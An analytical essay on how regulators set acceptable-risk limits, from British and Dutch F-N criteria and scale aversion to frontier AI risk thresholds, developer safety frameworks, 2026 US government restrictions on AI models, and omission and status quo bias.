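In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. HSE regulates workplace safety in Britain. Its limit comes from a decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where many people lived close to major industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after some improvements.

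HSE gave only this one point. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, extends it to a line by assuming a slope of −1, which makes the limit F = 0.01/N. The Dutch guideline for industrial sites has a slope of −2. For accidents that kill at least ten people, F × N² should stay below 0.001.

| Deaths | British limit, assuming a slope of −1 | Dutch guideline |
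|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a billion years |

The chemical plant described above would meet the British limit at every point, but its accidents that kill 60 or more people would be more than 360 times as frequent as the Dutch guideline allows.

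Neither number is a legal limit. HSE described its criteria as guidelines for people to interpret with common sense. According to HSE, the law requires employers and others who create risks to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors that it did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk, the risk of many people dying together. The 2001 document is now in the National Archive. HSE was republishing its framework as web pages and did not intend to change the principles (HSE, 2025).

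The Dutch number was only an "orienting value" for local authorities, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, a report from NIPV, the country's public safety institute. In 2024, a new planning law replaced the old test with zones around hazardous sites where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could harm people (NIPV, *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*). Authorities must still weigh the danger to groups, and some kept a number for doing so. The province of South Holland (Provincie Zuid-Holland), for example, wrote an orienting value into its own policy rules.

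### A hundred AI systems or one

Suppose a city of 100,000 people uses AI to run dangerous infrastructure. It could have a hundred independent systems, each serving 1,000 residents, with a 0.1% chance per year that any given system fails and kills everyone it serves. Or it could have one central system with a 0.1% chance per year of failing and killing the whole city. The expected deaths per year are the same:

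A hundred systems: 100 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 100

One system: 0.001 × 100,000 = 100

Each resident also has a 0.1% chance of dying in either case, so someone who cared only about their own safety would be indifferent. The cases differ because the central system's victims all die together.

Now suppose that the harm of an event that kills N people is N^α. The expected harm is 100 × 0.001 × 1,000^α for the hundred systems and 0.001 × 100,000^α for the central one. Dividing the second by the first gives

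100^α / 100 = 100^(α − 1)

The arrangements are equally bad if α is 1. The central system is 10 times worse if α is 1.5 and 100 times worse if α is 2.

An exponent of 2 is more extreme than it looks. A person with that exponent would still prefer the hundred systems if each had a yearly failure chance of just under 10%, instead of 0.1%. Few people would accept that for their own city, because nearly 10,000 residents would die in an average year, compared with 100 under the central system.

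A shared flaw would narrow the gap. If the operators all customized the same open-weight model, there might be a 0.01% chance per year that all hundred systems fail together and a 0.09% chance that any given one fails on its own. Expected deaths are still 100 a year, but for someone with α = 2, the central system is about 9 times worse instead of 100 times.

### When diffusion risks the larger disaster

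Scale aversion favors diffusion in the city, but it can also count against it, because wide access may let someone cause a disaster much larger than any accident in one city. Suppose the hundred systems create a one-in-ten-million chance per year that someone uses one to engineer a pandemic that kills 100 million people, and central control would prevent this. The pandemic adds 10 expected deaths a year to the 100 from accidents, so Ruth considers diffusion 10% worse. For someone with α = 2, diffusion goes from 100 times better than the central system to 100 times worse.

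Even a much smaller chance of a pandemic would change that person's choice. The two arrangements tie when diffusion raises the yearly chance of the pandemic by about one in a billion with α = 2, or about one in 35 million with α = 1.5. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, yet a strongly scale-averse person's choice of policy depends on them. Like risk aversion, scale aversion can therefore favor either arrangement, depending on which one makes the largest disasters less likely.

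### What people choose in experiments

Most experiments have not found people to be scale-averse. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked participants to choose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, participants tended to accept the risk of more deaths at once. In three they tended to avoid it, and three were mixed.

One of the studies asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse. In another study, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by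 10%.

Rheinberger (2010) designed an experiment to measure how people weigh the frequency of fatal road accidents against the number of deaths in each. Rheinberger and Treich report that he estimated an exponent of 0.84. With that exponent, the city's central system would be about half as bad as the hundred small ones. When he questioned participants afterward, they said that the authorities should be held responsible for repeated small accidents but that rare large ones were random.

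People seem to be scale-averse about some hazards. Itaoka and colleagues found this aversion in a study that included nuclear accidents, and 22 senior French officials showed it strongly in another study, though their responsibility for local safety may have affected their answers. An AI disaster would resemble a nuclear accident more than a car crash, since most victims would have little control over it and no experience of anything similar. People might therefore be more scale-averse about AI than about car crashes.

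The wording of a question also affects which option people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between two programs. One would save exactly 200. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When they described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% of respondents chose the certain program, but when they described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When James Druckman later described the outcomes both ways in the same question, 43% chose the certain program.

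These studies are weak evidence about AI. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives. Rheinberger and Treich also suggest that people may fail to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths. If so, this failure could produce an exponent below 1, and participants who noticed it might want to correct their answers.

### Should anyone be scale-averse?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued against scale aversion in 1968 with the example of a family of four who must fly when one of the four available planes has a hidden defect that will make it crash. If they take separate planes, one of them is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die and a 75% chance that nobody does. The expected number of deaths is one either way, and Schelling thought the family should fly together.

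The US president and vice president travel separately for the opposite reason, because the country needs at least one of them to survive. Civilization likewise needs survivors who can rebuild after a disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population when he was writing, would be far more than a million times worse than losing 200. After such a loss, hospitals, farms and courts might stop working, so many more people could suffer or die. A forecaster can count these further harms directly, without giving each of the original deaths extra weight.

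Fairness can also conflict with scale aversion, as Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one will die. Giving each an independent 50% chance of dying would be fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both die. In general, if people's risks are independent, making them more equal makes very high and very low death tolls more likely. Participants in an experiment by Keller and Sarin put fairness first. They could divide a scarce serum equally among 100 islanders or give it all to 50 of them. Both options had an expected toll of 10 deaths, and all but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, which made the number of deaths slightly less predictable.

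In the city, each resident faces the same risk under both arrangements, so Keeney's conflict does not arise. Someone could still prefer the central system because it makes people's fates equal, as when Schelling's family takes a single plane. But a disaster makes fates most equal when it kills everyone, and few people would think that equality makes it any better.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, object to calculating an accident's harm from the number of deaths, whatever the exponent. An accident can also be a signal of future trouble, so a small one can be very alarming if it reveals a danger that nobody understood. HSE's 2001 document gives the example of a 1993 canoeing trip in Lyme Bay on which four young people died. The government then introduced licensing for companies that offer such activities, even though deaths had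 been rare.

For AI, it matters how early the warnings come. Among the city's hundred systems, one would fail about every ten years and kill 1,000 people, and engineers could use what they learned from the first failure to fix the other systems. The central system would fail about once in a thousand years, and its first failure would kill everyone in the city. Someone with no scale aversion could therefore prefer the hundred systems, as long as the operators would learn from failures and repair the rest.

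HSE moved away from scale aversion too. In its guidance for chemical inspectors, it said that recent research had questioned building scale aversion into the mathematics, and told inspectors to base their judgments on expected deaths instead.

### Scale aversion in the shared forecast

Even mild scale aversion could lead Omar to choose centralization. Suppose he and Ruth agree that a disaster killing 80 million people, 1% of the world's population, would be 0.9 points worse than the ordinary good future. If Ruth counts all deaths equally, a catastrophe that killed everyone would be 100 times as bad, which gives her baseline loss of 90 points. Omar instead multiplies 0.9 by 100^α.

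| Exponent α | Points lost in a catastrophe | Centralization | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 43 | 86.9 | 92.5 |
| 1 | 90 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| 1.2 | 226 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| 1.5 | 900 | 78.3 | 49.7 |

The packages tie at an exponent of about 1.16. If Ruth and Omar had instead agreed on the value of a disaster that killed 80,000 people, the packages would tie at about 1.06, because the exponent would apply over a much wider range. The experiments are not precise enough to distinguish exponents this close together, and most of them involved far fewer deaths. Omar should therefore decide how bad extinction would be by considering directly what it would destroy, rather than by borrowing an exponent from research on traffic accidents.

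### Why limits on F-N curves give inconsistent results

A person can be scale-averse without accepting F-N limits. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that the limits can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Whether a plant passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the limit. Under a limit of F = 1/N, a plant fails if its only possible accident kills 100 people and has a frequency of 0.011 per year, which averages 1.1 deaths a year. A plant whose curve follows the limit exactly, up to 1,000 deaths, passes even though it kills about 7.5 people a year on average.

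*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example of the inconsistency. One system kills 10 people once every ten years, and another kills 100 people once every hundred years. Each exactly reaches a limit of 1/N per year on accidents that kill at least N people. If a regulator treats them as one system and adds their limits, the combined limit is 2/N. Accidents that kill at least 10 people then happen 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2, so the combined system reaches only 55% of what is allowed. If the accidents were 50% more frequent, each system would fail alone, but the two would pass together.

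This matters for the choice between centralization and diffusion because centralization can turn many activities into one. Two AI developers might both fail a test and then pass it by merging, without making anything safer. But if every developer gets the full limit, the total risk can grow with the number of developers, just as it can grow with the number of releases under a fixed limit on each release. HSE's criterion applies to a single industrial activity, such as all the chemical units that one company controls on one site, so a hundred developers that each just met it could together have such an accident every 50 years.

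Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing expected disutility instead, which is the expected utility rule applied to harm. The total expected disutility of a group of systems is then the same however the regulator divides them up. The regulator can measure the harm of N deaths as N^α, with α above 1 if the public is scale-averse, or count all deaths equally.

### Extending the British limit to extinction

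If the British limit continued at a slope of −1 to eight billion deaths, the highest tolerable frequency of human extinction would be

0.01 / 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹²

or 1.25 in a trillion per year. That is once in 800 billion years, about 58 times the age of the universe. Suppose the shared forecast covers a century. Its 1% chance of catastrophe under centralization is then about 1 in 10,000 per year, which is 80 million times the limit. The 5% chance under diffusion is about 400 million times the limit. Both packages fail, so a regulator who applied the limit strictly would reject both and get no help in choosing between them.

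HSE did not intend its criterion to cover the deaths of eight billion people. The criterion came from ministers' decision about what was tolerable for people around one group of industrial sites, and HSE warned that it might not be valid even for a dam burst or a crowd crush in a stadium. Extending it from 50 deaths to eight billion multiplies the death toll by 160 million and relies on a slope of −1, which was only an assumption in later guidance.

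Nobody could show that an AI system met such a limit, either. Engineers estimate how often a valve or pipeline fails from records of past failures, but no record could be long enough to confirm a rate of once in 800 billion years. The chance of a mistake in the estimate would be far higher than the limit itself.

Unlike extinction, a chemical accident leaves almost everyone alive to compensate the victims, punish the company and rewrite the rules. An F-N curve counts only deaths, so it leaves out later generations who would never be born and the harm of living under a tyranny. A regulator who compared the two packages on an F-N chart would therefore favor centralization for its lower risk of catastrophe, unless the tyranny killed many people.

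## How do regulators and AI developers decide what risk is acceptable?

Extending the risk limit for chemical plants to human extinction gave an unusable number, so an acceptable-risk threshold for AI has to come from somewhere else. Regulators of other technologies have looked at the risks people already take, asked people what risks they would accept, or compared the cost of safety with its benefits. Each method involves a judgment about what an activity's benefits are worth, although that judgment isn't visible in the resulting number.

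### Ways to set a limit

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed working out a society's risk tolerance from its behavior, a method economists call revealed preference. He compared death rates from activities such as driving and flying with estimates of their benefits in dollars. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. He also found that the risk they accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. A catastrophe caused by AI would kill people who never chose to use it, so Starr's findings would put AI under the stricter standard for involuntary risks.

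But behavior shows what risks people will accept only if they know the risks and have an alternative. Someone who drives to work on a dangerous road may have no bus to take. So in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought that current risks were too high, which is a problem for Starr's assumption that society has already settled on acceptable levels. They would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, but their ratings of current risk had little relation to their ratings of benefit. The group was small and unrepresentative, and its members didn't have to give anything up in exchange for lower risk.

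Cost–benefit analysis puts a price on the harm. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure Jones used, a safeguard that prevents two expected deaths is worth up to $20 million. Regulators of international shipping calculated how much benefit should justify each death. They measured benefits by company revenue and took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a fundamental scientific discovery may earn its developer little.

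British law gives more weight to safety. Employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a regulator defines that as more than five times the benefit, a company must pay up to $100 million for the safeguard that prevents two deaths. Regulators usually combine this rule with two limits on risk. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and a company doesn't have to do more about a risk below the lower limit. Critics say the rule is vague and discourages innovation.

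The choice between these rules can decide the policy even when people agree on every probability and outcome value. In the shared forecast, centralization is a precaution that gains 1.2 points on Ruth's values through its effects on catastrophe and tyranny, and loses 5 points in forgone benefits. A cost–benefit analyst would reject it. A regulator who required every precaution whose losses were less than five times its gains would insist on it, because the loss is only about 4.2 times the gain.

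### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Limits from different industries are hard to compare because they use different units.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US airliners | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
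| US nuclear plants | Prompt death of an average person living nearby, from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million per year |
| US rocket launches | Expected casualties among the public | 1 in 10,000 per launch |

The aviation limit of one failure per billion flight-hours applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately, so it is less strict than it sounds. European guidance on certifying aircraft explains how regulators arrived at it. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system faults per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them. A fleet that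 flew 50 million hours a year could meet the limit on every type of failure and still have five of these accidents a year.

Regulators therefore set the number by starting with the accident record of aircraft that people were already willing to board. They assumed air travel was worth roughly the risk passengers were taking, rather than calculating its value.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor for generating electricity. This comparison is reasonable if society needs the electricity anyway and only has to choose how to produce it, but it doesn't show that the electricity is worth the deaths from either source. The Commission's numerical goals also don't depend on how much electricity a plant produces. They allow the plant to add only a tiny amount to the risks its neighbors already face.

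Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country, according to Koessler and colleagues. Many accept a one-in-a-million chance per year that an individual will die. They agree much less about large accidents. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, one survey found acceptable frequencies ranging from one in a million per year, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion per year, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. A regulator who copied either number for AI would also copy a judgment about the benefits of a different activity.

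A fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe can rule out the option that someone prefers overall. In the shared forecast, any limit between 1% and 5% permits centralization and forbids diffusion, however large the benefits of diffusion. Ruth, who weighs those benefits, would prefer diffusion until its chance of catastrophe reached about 9%, assuming that the other three futures kept their relative chances. Someone who valued the outcomes as she does but squared the probabilities, as Buchak's rule permits, would accept barely more than 5%. So even people who rate the benefits equally may need different limits.

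### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

AI regulators and developers use three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is something the model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold combines the severity of a harm with its probability, as the aviation and nuclear limits do.

Compute is the easiest threshold to measure, but the least closely related to harm. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes such a threshold as a way to screen models, because more efficient algorithms and further training that uses little compute can make a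 model more dangerous without pushing it over the threshold. Koessler and colleagues would also use compute only to identify models that need closer study.

Capabilities reveal more about the danger, but the risk also depends on who has access to the model, how many of them want to do harm and what stands in their way. Suppose a regulator allows a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that someone uses a certain model to carry out a deadly biological attack. Each year, 20 groups would try. The developer's safeguards stop 99% of them, and each group that gets past the safeguards has a 1% chance of success. The yearly risk is about

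20 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.002

or 1 in 500, which is 20 times the limit. To meet the limit, the safeguards would have to stop 99.95% of the groups. If 40 groups tried instead of 20, the risk would double even though the model's capabilities had not changed.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable (its risk threshold), then trace the steps from a capability to the harm, and use the result to set its capability thresholds and safeguards. The company would then make most decisions by testing capabilities, which it can measure more reliably than risk.

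They give several reasons to state the acceptable risk. A limit on harm addresses what society cares about, while a limit on capability may restrict a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. If a company measures the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, it can avoid spending heavily on the smaller one. Choosing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing an inconvenient estimate. A risk threshold also doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so developers can find cheaper or better ones.

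The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. AI has caused few large accidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. A strict limit also gives developers a reason to underestimate the risk, and with so much uncertainty, a biased estimate can seem credible. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or have separate outside experts assess each step toward a disaster. Deciding which harms to count is also difficult, because people can use a general-purpose model in many ways that its developer could not foresee.

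Choosing the limit also means deciding how much to value a human life, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues argue that this difficulty is a reason to start early, because companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. This is sensible for current AI, but it lets a company proceed after exceeding its own limit.

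### What the rules require

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, its safeguards, the setting in which people use it or estimates of risk, so a company could keep the promise without stating any probability.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding. Signatories must say how they decide whether a risk is acceptable and give their reasons for releasing a model. They must also leave a safety margin, for example in case a model improves after testing or someone disables its safeguards. But the code permits risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as in numbers (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI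 Risk Management*, 2026). The code also leaves the developer to decide how much risk is too much.

California also relies on limits that companies choose. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they manage severe risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their framework, so a company that writes a vague one has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

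### What developers commit to

In late 2025, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, xAI and Meta described some harms precisely, but none stated what probability of those harms the company would accept. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse of its models, xAI set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Meta listed catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud.

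In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, comparing them with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while almost all the others scored below 10%. No company combined severity with probability, and none documented how it had chosen its tolerance. Google DeepMind expressly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

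These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a poor score could be more careful in practice than its framework suggests. The scoring also involved judgment. But readers can confirm from the frameworks that the probabilities are missing, and without them nobody outside a company can check whether it is keeping to its risk tolerance or has quietly raised it.

Ziosi and colleagues attribute part of the problem to developers using thresholds based on capability instead of risk. Crossing a capability threshold shows that a harm is possible but not how likely it is, which makes it hard to decide how strong the safeguards should be. Developers also apply their thresholds differently. Some treat crossing one as a reason to stop, others as a reason to add safeguards and continue. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets one acceptable accident rate for all aircraft manufacturers.

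The frameworks also rarely include a method for adding up different risks. Suppose a developer allows a 1-in-1,000 chance each of a disastrous cyberattack, a biological attack and a loss of control over a model. The developer could stay within all three limits and still create a total risk of almost 3 in 1,000. OpenAI and Anthropic also allow themselves to consider competitors' conduct when judging their own safeguards, so total risk could rise without any company seeming to add much to it.

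### Limits that nobody states

A company that releases a model has accepted some risk, whether or not it has quantified that risk. If its experts privately estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and it releases the model anyway, its risk tolerance for that release is at least 1 in 1,000. An outsider who sees only the capability test results cannot infer this tolerance, because the results do not include the experts' estimate.

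A verdict such as "low risk" is ambiguous. One assessor might use it for a 1-in-100 chance of disaster and another for 1 in 100,000. Like "a 5% risk is too high", it can also combine an estimate with a judgment about whether the risk is acceptable. Meta's framework is similarly unclear, because the company aims to reduce risks to "moderate" levels without defining the word.

The US government has also decided which models to allow without publishing a limit. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered three agencies to develop classified tests of AI's hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). He also told them to design a voluntary framework for developers. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

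Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

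Commerce's letter barely explained why the department considered the risk unacceptable. It cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country and identified no military use that the models enabled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export at all. The decision apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone could bypass a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the government for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

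OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, also had a restricted launch. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a wide release by July 8. Conner, who described the arrangement as de facto licensing in October, had already made that case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic. He accepts that another administration might have restricted Anthropic's models too, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow courts to review such decisions.

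Both interventions began before the government finished its voluntary framework, a seven-page document dated July 31 that it has refused to release. In response to a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, officials withheld all 30 records they had found, totaling 60 pages (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026)). According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the large AI companies have read the framework, but the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Developers cannot plan to meet a limit they are unable to read, so secrecy may favor centralization even if the limit itself does not.

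Nobody can infer the government's risk tolerance from these decisions. It would have withdrawn the models whether it put the chance of a serious cyberattack at 10% and was willing to accept 5%, or put it at 1% and was willing to accept 0.5%. It might have restored them 18 days later because it had lowered its estimate or because it had raised its tolerance. Starr's method doesn't work here because it requires a known risk.

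Publishing a test of hacking ability could reveal weaknesses to attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But a government could still publish the probability of harm it will accept, as aviation regulators do with their one-in-a-billion limit, while keeping the tests secret.

### Why the number of developers matters

Even a published limit would not control the total risk if it applied to each developer separately. American rocket regulators had a similar problem within a single launch, where separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast together allowed 90 in a million. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI regulator could likewise set a total and divide it among developers, but the number of developers can change.

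Suppose the public will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe per century, the shared forecast's figure for centralization if it covers a century. A single developer could then have a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per year. If n developers each have an independent yearly risk L, the formula for separate actors gives a total over a century of

1 − (1 − L)^(100n)

With five developers at 1 in 10,000 each, the total risk is 4.9%, almost the same as the forecast's 5% under diffusion, even though each developer meets the limit that kept the risk at 1% when there was only one.

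| Developers | Total risk per century if each has a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year | Yearly limit on each that keeps the total at about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 50 | 39% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 500 | 99% | 1 in 5 million |

For the same overall tolerance, diffusion therefore requires a much stricter limit on each developer than centralization does. Dividing the tolerated risk among developers keeps the overall risk within the limit even if their risks have shared causes, because the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The individual limits may be stricter than necessary, though, because shared causes can keep the overall risk well below that sum.

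A regulator who wants to keep the total risk fixed must either tighten every developer's limit whenever a new one enters or refuse to let new ones in. Refusing them is a form of centralization. Tightening the limit also has a drawback, because a small developer may be unable to prove that its risk is below 1 in 5 million, even if it is.

Open weights make the division even harder, because a regulator cannot count the people who download and modify a model. The limit would then have to apply to the decision to publish the weights and cover any harm others might do with them. Regulators would also have to decide how much of that harm to attribute to the original developer, a question Koessler and colleagues raise about AI risk limits in general.

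The acceptable total risk can differ between the two packages because their benefits differ. Ruth's 9% limit on catastrophe under diffusion would allow nine developers at 1 in 10,000 per year each, while a 1% limit would allow only one.

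## Is restricting AI judged by a different standard from releasing it?

Limits on the chance of a disaster usually apply to releasing a model. Regulators rarely set a matching limit on how many people may die because a useful model arrived late. Someone who accepts the shared forecast and Ruth's outcome values might still choose centralization because they judge harm from releasing AI more strictly than harm from restricting it.

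Psychologists have studied two biases that could produce this double standard. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm that people cause by acting more severely than equal or greater harm that they allow by doing nothing. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. The two biases often favor the same option, since keeping things as they are usually requires no action.

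### Experiments on vaccination

In 1990, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who only wanted the child to survive should accept any rate below 10. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most participants answered well below 9, and that the reluctant ones accepted about 5 on average. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 children in 10,000, leaving the child exposed to the larger risk from the flu.

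The reluctance fell sharply when participants learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. Many people seem to object to harming someone who would otherwise have been safe. Opponents of seeding hurricanes similarly argued that even if seeding reduced the total harm, the altered storm would hurt different people, and officials would be responsible. Releasing AI also changes who suffers, because the victims of an attack with a published model are mostly not the patients who would have died waiting for a cure.

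The bias also appears among parents making real decisions. *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (Asch, Baron and colleagues, 1994) surveyed readers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had refused it for their children or said they would. These parents were more likely to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating, but they also showed more omission bias, even after the researchers adjusted for those beliefs. The sample was small and unusual, but it suggests that both probability estimates and omission bias affect real choices.

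Critics doubt that omission bias is general. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that the earlier questions made people look more reluctant to vaccinate than they were. When they gave 103 students and 192 other adults a choice between equal risks from a disease and a vaccine, a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. People's choices depended mainly on which bad result they expected to regret more. Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data that still showed omission bias, although some participants had the opposite bias, toward action. They argued that omission bias matters even if only a substantial minority have it.

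*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgments of blame, and there were some signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. Omission bias is probably real, but it may affect how people blame a government for its AI policy more than which policy they would choose themselves.

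### Experiments on the status quo

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, mostly business students, imaginary decisions to make. In one, students divided a budget between making cars safer and making highways safer. When the question mentioned no existing split, 18% chose to spend 70% on cars. When that was the existing split, 52% chose it, and when the existing split was different, 16% did. Across all the questions, the results implied that if two options were equally popular, making one the status quo would lead 59% of people to choose it.

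The bias also affected decisions about amounts. Students playing a water commissioner had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. When the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought, they gave it 153,000 on average. When the previous commissioner had given it 300,000, they gave it 200,000. An official deciding how many AI developers to license might likewise start from a predecessor's number.

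In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of the questions with more than 600 Americans. They found the bias in three, including the one about the safety budget, but little sign of it in the fourth, where people chose the color of a car they had ordered. Changing the color would have cost almost nothing and carried little uncertainty. In the other three, participants may have assumed that a change would be costly or risky, so some of their preference for the status quo may have been reasonable caution.

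### How a missed gain becomes a loss

Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. It can cause status quo bias, because people often measure gains and losses against the status quo. Bostrom and Ord give the example of credit card companies, which lobbied for shops to call the difference between their cash and card prices a "cash discount" rather than a card surcharge. The prices were the same either way, but customers would mind losing a discount less than paying a surcharge.

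Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured a similar effect by asking students about moving a company's office. On a comparable scale, students would pay about 10% more rent to move from an older building to a newer one, but wanted a rent cut of about 22% to move the other way. They weighted losing the better office a little more than twice as heavily as gaining it.

Weighing losses twice as heavily as gains is enough to make someone keep whichever AI policy is already in place. The table uses the points from the shared forecast, which measure how far each package falls short of a guaranteed exceptional future.

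| Effect of switching | From centralization to diffusion | From diffusion to centralization |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | −4.0 | +4.0 |
| Lasting tyranny | +3.2 | −3.2 |
| Exceptional future instead of an ordinary one | +4.6 | −4.6 |
| Total with gains and losses weighted equally | +3.8 | −3.8 |
| Total with losses doubled | −0.2 | −11.6 |

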